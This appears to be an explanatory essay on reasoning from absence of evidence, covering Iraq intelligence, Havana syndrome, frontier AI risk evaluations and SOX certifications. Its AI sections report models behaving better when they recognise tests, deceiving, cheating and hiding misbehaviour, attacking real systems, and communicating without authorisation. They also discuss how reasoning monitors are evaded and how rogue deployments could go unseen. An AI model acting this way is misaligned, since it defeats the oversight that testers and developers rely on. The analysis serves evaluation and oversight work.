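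Someone who was 80% sure that Iraq had a weapons programme could reasonably still have believed it in March. If the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding an existing programme in three months, their failure to find one should have lowered that confidence to 67%. Three more such periods without a finding would have lowered it to 20%, provided the inspectors had an independent 50% chance in each.

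After the invasion, the Iraqi government could no longer keep searchers out. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that it had found no stocks of biological agents, no mobile facilities for making them and no substantial chemical stockpiles. On nuclear weapons, it did more than report finding nothing. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its programme after 1991, and judged that the best explanation for the tubes was that Iraq wanted them for rockets.

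The agencies' defenders asked how anyone could have concluded before the war that Iraq had no weapons. Other major intelligence services had made the same mistake, and after the 1991 Gulf War US agencies had found that Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was far larger than they had thought. According to the Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks. Even a spy close to one of them might not have been able to establish whether Iraq still had weapons.

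The commission accepted much of this defence. It did not fault the agencies for suspecting Iraq, but thought they should have been "less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew. Iraq's record justified starting with a high suspicion and expecting searches to miss things, but not ignoring a tube that matched a rocket. In an account by Defense Media Network, the political scientist James Wirtz described analysts who thought no rational government would accept the political damage of deception unless it had something to hide. He said nobody observed that "we can't disconfirm this anymore."

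The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' assessments. The Independent reported that Lord Butler's review in Britain had likewise cleared the government of directly pressing analysts to change their position. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure, wrote that he would have liked to blame the Bush administration but that his research did not support it. In an exchange with Thomas Powers in the *New York Review of Books*, he warned that blaming politics would lead people to expect too much from future estimates. Powers replied that the CIA had been more than wrong, because its evidence had been so sparse and inconclusive.

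### What analysts should do when evidence is missing

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, had written about this problem before the Iraq estimate, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He advised analysts to list several hypotheses and ask what they should expect to see, and not to see, if each were true. An army about to attack has to move fuel and ammunition, so if analysts can watch the depots and nothing moves, that is evidence against an attack. Analysts should prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, because a single piece of evidence can be consistent with all of them.

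Heuer also warned against dismissing deception for lack of evidence, since a well-planned deception leaves little. He wanted analysts to keep the possibility open until they had disproved it or at least searched for it systematically and found nothing. An analyst who follows this advice can still suspect concealment but must weigh that suspicion against other explanations. The rocket hypothesis had less evidence against it than the centrifuge hypothesis did.

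US agencies now work under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, and it has since amended the directive, most recently to require annual training. Several of the rules address mistakes made over Iraq:

- Analysts must identify critical gaps in their information and work with collectors to fill them.
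- When they describe how good a source is, they should consider possible denial and deception.
- If an assumption bridges an important gap, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.
- They should assess plausible alternatives and name indicators that, if detected, would change their judgement.
- They should tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

An analyst who followed these rules in 2002 would have had to state that the case for centrifuges assumed Iraq was lying about rockets, and what evidence would show otherwise. ODNI does not ask analysts to estimate how likely they would have been to find evidence if a threat were real, so two agencies can follow the directive, both find nothing, and still disagree because they assume different detection rates. The directive also requires analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong,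 so reporting "we found nothing" is not always enough.

The directive assigns numerical ranges to words for probability. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, and "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%.

### The anomalous health incidents

From 2016 onwards, hundreds of US diplomats and intelligence personnel reported symptoms that became known as Havana syndrome, which the government calls anomalous health incidents. US agencies assessed the cases twice and published declassified versions of the assessments in March 2023 and January 2025. Nava (2026) reported in *Outgoing DNI Tulsi Gabbard rescinds ‘ethically flawed’ Biden-era Havana Syndrome findings* that both assessments rated it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. They suggested earlier medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors as other explanations.

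Two of the seven agencies behind the January 2025 assessment partly disagreed. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon on a small number of people. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these cases.

Different assumptions about the search could produce a disagreement of this size. The table is for an analyst who starts at 50% and assumes that a search never reports an attack that did not happen.

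| Assumed chance of finding evidence of an attack | Belief after finding none | ODNI's term |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | Very unlikely |
| 40% | 38% | Unlikely |
| 10% | 47% | Roughly even chance |

The agencies also had medical and technical evidence, so their real disagreement was probably more complicated.

On 11 June 2026 ODNI withdrew both assessments. 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026) reported that a deputy director signed the memo and addressed it to the entire intelligence community. According to KEYT, ODNI alleged that the assessments had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. It also alleged that officials had limited intelligence collection to protect a conclusion that "relied on absence of evidence". The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) welcomed the withdrawal. According to New India Abroad,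 he complained that the 2023 assessment had misrepresented an NIH study.

Relying on absence of evidence is legitimate if evidence would probably have turned up. The allegation that officials cut back collection is more damaging. If they reduced a search's chance of finding an attack from 80% to 40%, finding nothing would support "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely". They would also have made it harder for anyone to discover the mistake.

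Withdrawing a negative judgement does not establish the opposite. An official told The Washington Times (2026) that ODNI had withdrawn the assessments over faulty tradecraft, which is a criticism of the reasoning and leaves the cause of the symptoms open. In July the Pentagon said it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected and renamed its investigating team after "directed energy", the suspected type of weapon. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth*, took this as a sign that the government was treating directed energy as a security concern. A government can do that as a precaution, and neither the payments nor the new name is evidence that anyone used such a weapon. When ODNI withdrew the assessments, KEYT reported it was unclear whether a new investigation would follow.

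### AI models that may recognise a test

An AI model can mislead testers without any elaborate plan. If it can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better when it can, its test results may not carry over to ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 300 tests, but recognised 180 of them and would have behaved well in those regardless. Only the other 120 provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 1% to 2.5%. If it recognised all 300, the results would provide no evidence about ordinary use. Models also mistake real situations for tests, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems that it took for a simulation.

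OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a partial check on this problem. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, put GPT-5 in more than 180 simulated environments designed to provoke it. GPT-5 acted deceptively in roughly 4% of runs, compared with 8% for OpenAI's earlier model o3. GPT-5 was sometimes aware that it was being evaluated, so the drop by itself could have meant that it was better at recognising tests. But OpenAI also monitored both models' written reasoning in a large sample of real conversations, and flagged deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's responses and 4.8% of o3's. The similar fall in ordinary use makes it less likely that GPT-5 was behaving well only for testers.

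OpenAI reported that this monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations in an internal set of examples. The figure covers many types of deception, some of them minor, so the monitor may do worse on the rare kinds that matter most.

### METR's checklist for GPT-5

METR spent three weeks testing whether GPT-5 could pose a catastrophic risk by acting on its own. Part of its case against this risk was that the model performed far below the level that would worry METR, so it had to consider whether GPT-5 had underperformed on purpose. METR used an older OpenAI model to check the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. If that monitor had caught every case, the result would imply a rate below about 0.4%, but the system card doesn't give the monitor's detection rate.

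When METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they found that GPT-5 sometimes thought about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the type of evaluation. It identified the exact task in one run, but named the wrong evaluation or organisation in others. METR could no longer assume that the model was unaware of the test, although this was not evidence of deliberate underperformance.

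METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer a checklist. The table lists some of the assumptions METR needed, with a summary of OpenAI's answer to each and the kind of claim it contains.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | Nobody artificially suppressed its relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | What OpenAI did |
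| The model is not much better at underperforming or sabotage than earlier ones | Its measured abilities fit the trend, and there is no particular reason to think its reasoning is harder to monitor | What OpenAI expected |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | There is no known evidence that directly contradicts the core results, and no known technique that would drastically improve performance | What OpenAI was aware of |

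The first answer matters most for the 789 runs. Training that punishes a model for writing down bad intentions could teach it to leave them out, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would then have a much lower detection rate. OpenAI controlled the training, so it could answer this from direct knowledge. Its statement that it knew of no contradictory evidence is the weakest kind of negative claim, like the daughter's "I haven't seen it". The statement still has some value, because OpenAI had studied the model for longer than METR and with more access.

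On this basis, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to significantly mislead researchers about its abilities. It thought a sufficiently capable model could undermine tests like these, but that doing so reliably and undetected would have required an unlikely jump in ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the monitoring with detecting many cases of cheating on the tests, and says the checklist increased confidence that the results were not misleading. The detected cheating helps check the method because it shows that GPT-5's reasoning revealed at least some conduct its developers did not want.

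Outsiders have less information than METR did. Sato, who worked on the evaluation, said that METR had redacted details and specific wording from the checklist but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. "No direct training pressure" may not rule out indirect pressure, and readers can't check how the full answer dealt with it.

In November 2025, METR used the same approach on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, and was more explicit about the limits. METR had not independently verified OpenAI's answers and assumed they were true. It examined 81 transcripts and "found no indication" that the model had considered underperforming or tampering in a way that would make it look less capable. The monitor checked 51 of them and flagged seven, which staff reviewed and judged false alarms. Staff read the other 30 themselves.

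METR had previously found that the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning. If it did equally well here, the 51 transcripts put the upper bound at about 7% of runs. The bound would be higher if the model was trying to keep its reasoning from revealing anything. METR also hadn't reviewed the reasoning from all the runs behind its main capability score, though it hoped to do so in future. It acknowledged that it might not have found direct evidence even if the model had been underperforming.

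METR gave more weight to evidence that did not depend on inferring what the model was thinking. The score fitted the trend from earlier models, OpenAI's expectations and the results of other tests. The model was also unreliable on long tasks, which made sophisticated sabotage less likely.

### What evaluators do now

METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model also sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI had noticed this behaviour in internal use and reported it, which reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse. METR added that it could be more concerned by a future model with far fewer visible faults.

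METR also treated visible misbehaviour as reassuring, as anyone who finds a clean record worrying should. Its reasoning therefore differs from the reasoning about Iraq, though the two may sound alike. Suppose that of 100 models, 50 misbehave openly, 45 behave well and 5 hide their misbehaviour. A clean record rules out the first 50. The chance that a model misbehaves at all falls from 55% to 10%, but the chance that it is hiding misbehaviour rises from 5% to 10%. If hidden misbehaviour is the greater danger, a clean record can be more worrying than a few visible faults.

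The example assumes that models which misbehave openly are not hiding anything worse, but Sol might have been doing both. Catching clumsy misbehaviour is weak evidence that a monitor would catch careful misbehaviour. METR's reassurance rested partly on OpenAI's practices, including its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. METR also wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are simply learning to avoid detection, because checking this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

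METR had obtained more of this access for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's grounds included "noteworthy absences of evidence", and it gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment or to tests that measure a model's tendency to misbehave. Outside artificial scenarios, METR was not aware of any model taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

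That finding depends on whether METR would have heard about such an action, so METR also studied how well the models could hide one. It learned from the companies' descriptions of their models that the most capable ones could not reason at length without writing it down. It also tested the models on four benchmarks without written reasoning. If a model must write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, a serious plan should leave traces. The METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitoring defeated existing monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

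METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. This is more useful than a report that no rogue agents were found, because it identifies a kind of search that would find a large deployment. It does not establish whether anyone would think to start that search.

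In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. It would also ask whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm. METR would need to repeat both inquiries as models improve. In its account of the first risk report, it expected harder-to-stop rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

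## What counts as an indication

Suppose accountants review 1,000 companies, 200 of which have a material weakness. They notice something odd at 180 of those 200 and at 160 of the other 800, but they report it only if they consider it serious. They report something at 60 of the companies with a weakness and 8 of those without one. The remaining 932 companies all receive the same letter, which says that nothing has come to the accountants' attention.

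| What the accountants saw | Flawed companies | Sound companies | Chance that such a company is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something serious enough to report | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| Something odd, but not serious enough | 120 | 152 | 44% |
| Nothing odd | 20 | 640 | 3% |

Of the 932 companies with a clean letter, 140 are flawed, so a company with a clean letter has a 15% chance of being flawed. But those companies fall into two very different groups, and a lender would want to know which group a company is in. If the accountants had done the same work but reported every oddity, a clean letter would have meant a 3% chance of a flaw.

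The accountants set their threshold by the strength of the evidence, but AI developers more often set theirs by how much a model can do. A developer might test whether a model can replace a weapons expert and find that it can't, but that it saves an expert a lot of time. The developer can then truthfully report that the model is below the threshold, and a reader told only that won't learn about the time saved.

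### Sorting the newest statements

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as determining that both models met its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity and its lower "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and that only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and also reports that AI is automating some components of this research while humans remain involved.

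The table sorts these and some of Anthropic's statements by what the developer claimed.

| Kind of statement | Model | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and found none | Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak (a way around its safeguards) |
| Found something below the threshold | Gemini 4 Argon | Automation of some parts of AI research, but no significant end-to-end acceleration |
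| Found something below the threshold | GPT-6.2 Sol | Self-improvement ability short of the High level |
| Found something below the threshold | Mythos 5.1 | Modest gains in biology and chemistry, but not enough to replace rare experts |
| Inconclusive | Mythos 5.1 | A score in the higher-risk range on influence campaigns |
| Cannot rule out | Mythos 5.1 | Ability to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons |

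The last entry could be recorded as either a positive finding or a precaution, depending on which part of Anthropic's system card one reads. In the summary, Anthropic "judged" that Mythos 5.1 has this ability, which it calls CB-1. In the body, Anthropic was less sure and wrote that it treats its recent models conservatively, as if they had the ability.

OpenAI's Critical and High determinations are positive findings, so they fit none of these groups. The company released the models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

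Adjectives often set the threshold in these statements. "No significant end-to-end acceleration" leaves room for acceleration that is insignificant or affects only part of the process. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it reported "no new concerning alignment properties", which could be true even if the model shared a serious flaw with its predecessor. Anthropic later recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software, and found that Opus 5 also took severely harmful actions there, though less often.

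Each company also sets its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and devise attacks on them without human direction. To reach Anthropic's upper tier, a model must be able to conduct whole cyber operations autonomously, develop novel offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. A model that could find and exploit new flaws, but not run an operation from start to finish, might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in its lower tier, though approaching the upper one. That does not establish that Mythos 5.1 is less dangerous than a model OpenAI calls Critical.

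A developer can tell readers more by setting two thresholds. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published terms, recorded that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an "alert threshold" for cybersecurity but not the critical level. The accountants' equivalent would be a separate letter to the 272 companies in the middle group. By April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) had since added "tracked" capability levels in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

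### Could Mythos 5.1 replace a rare expert?

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists, from designing a weapon to deploying it. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, but several of the results could be evidence that the model crosses it.

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
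|---|---|
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting how well they work, compared with 57 skilled people | Beat the 75th percentile of human scores; one run beat the best person at prediction |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Beat a specialised protein model using only its own knowledge |
| Biology experts' ratings of its help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time |
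| Planning exercise for teams of biologists | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |

Anthropic set benchmarks of "notable capability" for the two automated tests, and Mythos 5.1 passed at least the first benchmark on each. Anthropic treats these tests as early indicators. A model that can replace a rare expert should pass them, but a model can pass without being able to do the rest of the expert's job.

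In the planning exercise, teams had to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with experts in using AI models. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The strongest generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepted that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, though the specialists spotted technical problems the model had missed.

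Anthropic relied mainly on reports from people who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They said it rarely produced a new idea and kept returning to the same design. It told users that practical obstacles were not a problem and changed its answer only when challenged, and some of its figures for yields and doses turned out to be guesses. Better prompting reduced some of these faults, but the weak ideas and gaps in knowledge remained. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

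These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace such an expert. But Anthropic published a rating scale without stating what ratings would have led it to the opposite conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. If a quarter of qualified chemists would have given the model a 4, there is a 42% chance that none of three would do so, and about a 6% chance that none of ten would.

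The review also criticised Anthropic for not disclosing any outside assessment of this judgement, although METR had examined the model's ability to automate AI research. An outsider with access to the unpublished ratings could have checked both what Anthropic counted as an indication and what it found.

### An influence test that could not give a yes

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. Its task was to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and to inflame divisions between groups in the other. The simulation banned accounts and limited posting, so the model had to adapt. Anthropic used versions of the models with reduced safety training, ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, and reported the median score at the hardest level.

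| Model | Voter suppression, out of 32 | Polarisation, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The company's upper tier for manipulation, Tier 2, requires a model to run such operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. The model must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Mythos 5.1's scores fell in this tier's range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was saturated and the targets were simulated.

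Both reasons are sound. A test with a maximum score of 32 cannot distinguish a model that barely deserves 29 from one that would score 60 on a longer scale, and simulated targets cannot show whether a real person would come to trust the model. But these limits mean that the test alone could support only two conclusions, "below the threshold" and "inconclusive", and no score could establish that a model had reached Tier 2.

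An inconclusive result can still change a reader's belief. Suppose 95% of models above the threshold would score this high, and so would half of the strong models below it. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that Mythos 5.1 was above the threshold should now raise that to 32%. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test and working on its safeguards in the meantime. The finished versions of the model, with full safety training, refused both tasks.

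### Rewording the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic used to define CB-2 by whether a model could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, but now defines it by whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research among the changes to the company's policy since its previous risk report.

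In the new definition, Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as the primary barrier to developing novel weapons, so the threshold marks the point at which a model would remove that barrier. "Significantly help" is also hard to apply to a general assistant that speeds up most scientific work. A threshold that every strong model crosses doesn't help a developer decide which models need extra protection.

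But the wording may have decided the result for Mythos 5.1. The biology experts' median rating meant the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. Many readers would call that significant help, but it falls short of substituting for a world-leading specialist.

The new threshold can also miss an increase in danger. If a model let a team's rare expert finish in one year instead of three, the risk would rise even though the model had replaced nobody. Substitution is also hard to test, because testers must compare the model with experts, who are scarce. The models were already so close to CB-2 that Anthropic qualified its June judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of it.

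The outside review applied the new wording without objecting to it. The change also matters less in practice because Anthropic restricted both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more tightly in biology than its weaker models. But "does not cross CB-2" can mean different things before and after the change, and a reader who compares the two statements may not realize that the standard is different. Anthropic could avoid this by reporting each result against both wordings for a time.

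### METR's review of the "very low" rating

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report in May, using some unpublished material from Anthropic, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

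Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought it provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. A single answer can matter a great deal in this kind of survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace them, and 19 answer no while one leaves the question blank. The company can report 19 noes and a blank. If it reports 20 noes, it claims that nobody thought the model could replace them, when the person who didn't answer might have.

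METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had drawn the line at full automation of AI research. It thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that a model could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, and that this could also contribute to a catastrophe. A search for full automation would return a null result for such a model. Anthropic considered both possibilities in its September system card, reporting that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and that it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress.

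METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

The absence of public reports is itself a null result, and its strength depends on whether someone would have noticed and spoken up. A model that had taken over a whole field of research would be hard to miss after months of public use, but one that had made a company's researchers twice as fast might attract little attention outside the company. The missing reports are therefore stronger evidence for the narrow claim about full automation than against METR's worry about acceleration.

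METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning. It also prepared an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Surveys can also produce overestimates. In April 2026, technical staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and METR suspects this estimate was too high.

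### Strong scores presented as reassurance

A year earlier, Stein-Perlman had criticised developers for reporting strong results and concluding that their models were safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four published biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was reaching saturation. But OpenAI placed o3 just short of its High threshold without saying what results would have put it over that threshold.

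Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores for comparison. It said the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, but OpenAI did not say what score would be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also thought developers had drawn out their models' abilities poorly, so the true scores were probably higher.

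He asked developers to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. Anthropic has since done this for CoBench, a test of AI research ability in which a model must diagnose problems that the company's engineers have already solved. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that a model able to replace the company's research staff should score at least 85%. Readers can dispute the figure, but they know what result would count against the company's conclusion.

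For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined biological testing at eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that four had apparently published nothing about such testing. Among the others, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached or passed expert scores on most of the public question sets.

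Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common tests. Its questions cover problems in laboratory work whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and Mythos 5.1 later scored 58%.

Ho and Berg found that the tests provide much better evidence of low risk than of high risk. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but a good result is hard to interpret because answering questions is easier than making a weapon. Some sceptics think that would-be attackers would mainly lack manual skill, which takes practice, or access to a well-equipped laboratory, and the tests measured neither properly. Ho and Berg thought that the sceptics might be overstating these obstacles, and that settling the matter would require studies of people doing real laboratory work.

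Anthropic may have set a threshold that was impossible to reach when it tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so a group using the model would have needed 125%. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so 125% may have been achievable. If the maximum was 100%, every model would have stayed below the threshold, and the result would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.

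Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Opus 4, which it did because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

### From incapability to safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability. Until spring 2025, developers relied on the first argument for biological weapons. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might be dangerous in this way. OpenAI "decided to treat" its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry.

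By 2026, safeguards often determined whether a developer could release a model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people could use it for other work (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It later credited strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity with allowing it to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

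A developer that protects a model as if it were dangerous does not need to prove that it isn't, so the disputed thresholds for ability become less important. But readers then have to assess a different null result, that nobody has found a serious way around the safeguards, and developers also decide what counts as serious. Anthropic found no jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1, which leaves open how many less severe ones it knew about.

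Stein-Perlman noticed similar choices in 2025. xAI reported that its model answered none of a set of harmful requests by default, and 1% when a tester used a jailbreak. Yet the model did not refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. Stein-Perlman said this might be intentional, if xAI wanted its filters to cover only a narrow range of requests. Anthropic claimed to protect its models against theft by most attackers, but its standard excluded many insiders. Anthropic had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman presumed that the company could not have met the old one.

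A null result for the finished product can also hide a missing layer of protection. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test asked the model to help evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. Every version with full safeguards refused. But when SecureBio tested an early version with the external biological filters switched off, the model itself rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

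Someone who tested only the full product would have found nothing wrong, but the fault would have mattered if the filters had failed, as Anthropic's did on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

### Signals that never reach the certifier

Other people may decide what counts as an indication before the person who signs the statement does. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed models communicating with one another without authorisation, but nobody escalated its significance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a section on unintended communication between agents.

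An executive who signs a statement in the meantime can honestly write "we are not aware of any unauthorised communication", if "we" means the people the executive has heard from. If it means the company, the statement is false. To calculate how much the statement should reassure a reader, the detection rate needs one more factor:

chance that the certifier hears = detection rate × chance that somebody passes the finding on

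Suppose a monitoring team would detect 90% of serious problems and never raises a false alarm. If the team passes everything it detects to the certifier, a report of "no indication" should lower a reader's estimate of the probability of a serious problem from 20% to 2.4%. If it passes on only half of what it detects, the same report should lower that estimate only to about 12%. Even perfect monitoring would help little in the second case, because the certifier would still be unaware of half the problems.

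Outside evaluators also depend on information being passed along within a company. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR relied largely on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of a team that follows AI research capabilities. When OpenAI told METR in 2025 that it knew of no evidence contradicting the results for GPT-5, its answer could include only what had reached the people who wrote it.

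Staff can fail to report a real problem even when each of them makes a reasonable decision. Suppose three teams each see a weak sign that a model is misbehaving. Each sign is twice as likely if the model is misbehaving as if it is not, and the signs are independent. A team that initially thinks there is a 20% chance of misbehavior will raise its estimate to 33%. If the company's rule is to escalate anything more likely than not, all three teams will stay silent. Someone who also started at 20% but saw all three signs would reach 67% and have to report it. To find such a problem, the certifier has to ask the teams what they noticed and decided not to report.

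## What a positive finding would cost the searcher

A search can also fail because the people running it would rather not find anything. A company that reports weak financial controls may have to pay more for capital, and an auditor who insists on reporting them may lose a client. Researchers have measured this problem best in US financial reporting, where they can check whether a company that corrects its accounts had previously warned of weak controls.

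### What US executives certify

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief must each sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report, and they are personally answerable if it is false. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no significant falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious flaws in the company's financial controls. Unlike the daughter who says "I haven't seen it", they cannot honestly sign without looking, because they must also certify that they have evaluated the company's disclosure procedures.

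Section 404 covers the financial controls themselves, such as a rule that one employee approves a payment and another makes it. Managers must assess these controls every year and report whether they are effective. According to PwC's *Material weakness disclosures in an IPO*, a newly listed company begins these assessments with its second annual report. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them.

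Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands do not need the auditor's opinion, nor do many recently listed companies for up to five years. Since 2020, most smaller companies with revenue under $100 million have also been exempt. These low-revenue companies must still maintain effective controls and provide both executives' certifications, as freewritings.law's *new definitions of accelerated and large accelerated filer* (2020) explains.

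Accountants sort flaws in controls by how much damage they could do. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's accounts. Managers must report it to the auditor and the audit committee, but can still tell investors that the controls are effective. If they find even one material weakness, they must tell investors that the controls are not effective. Managers who want a clean report therefore have a reason to classify a borderline flaw as a significant deficiency.

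Managers can also fix the flaw before the end of the year. The annual assessment describes the controls on its closing date, so a material weakness that they found in March and repaired by November may not appear in it.

### How often companies give a warning

*How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that had restated their accounts and could be shown to have had a material weakness while the accounts were wrong. Only 32.4% had reported a weakness in that period. The rest had said their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share reporting a weakness fell over time.

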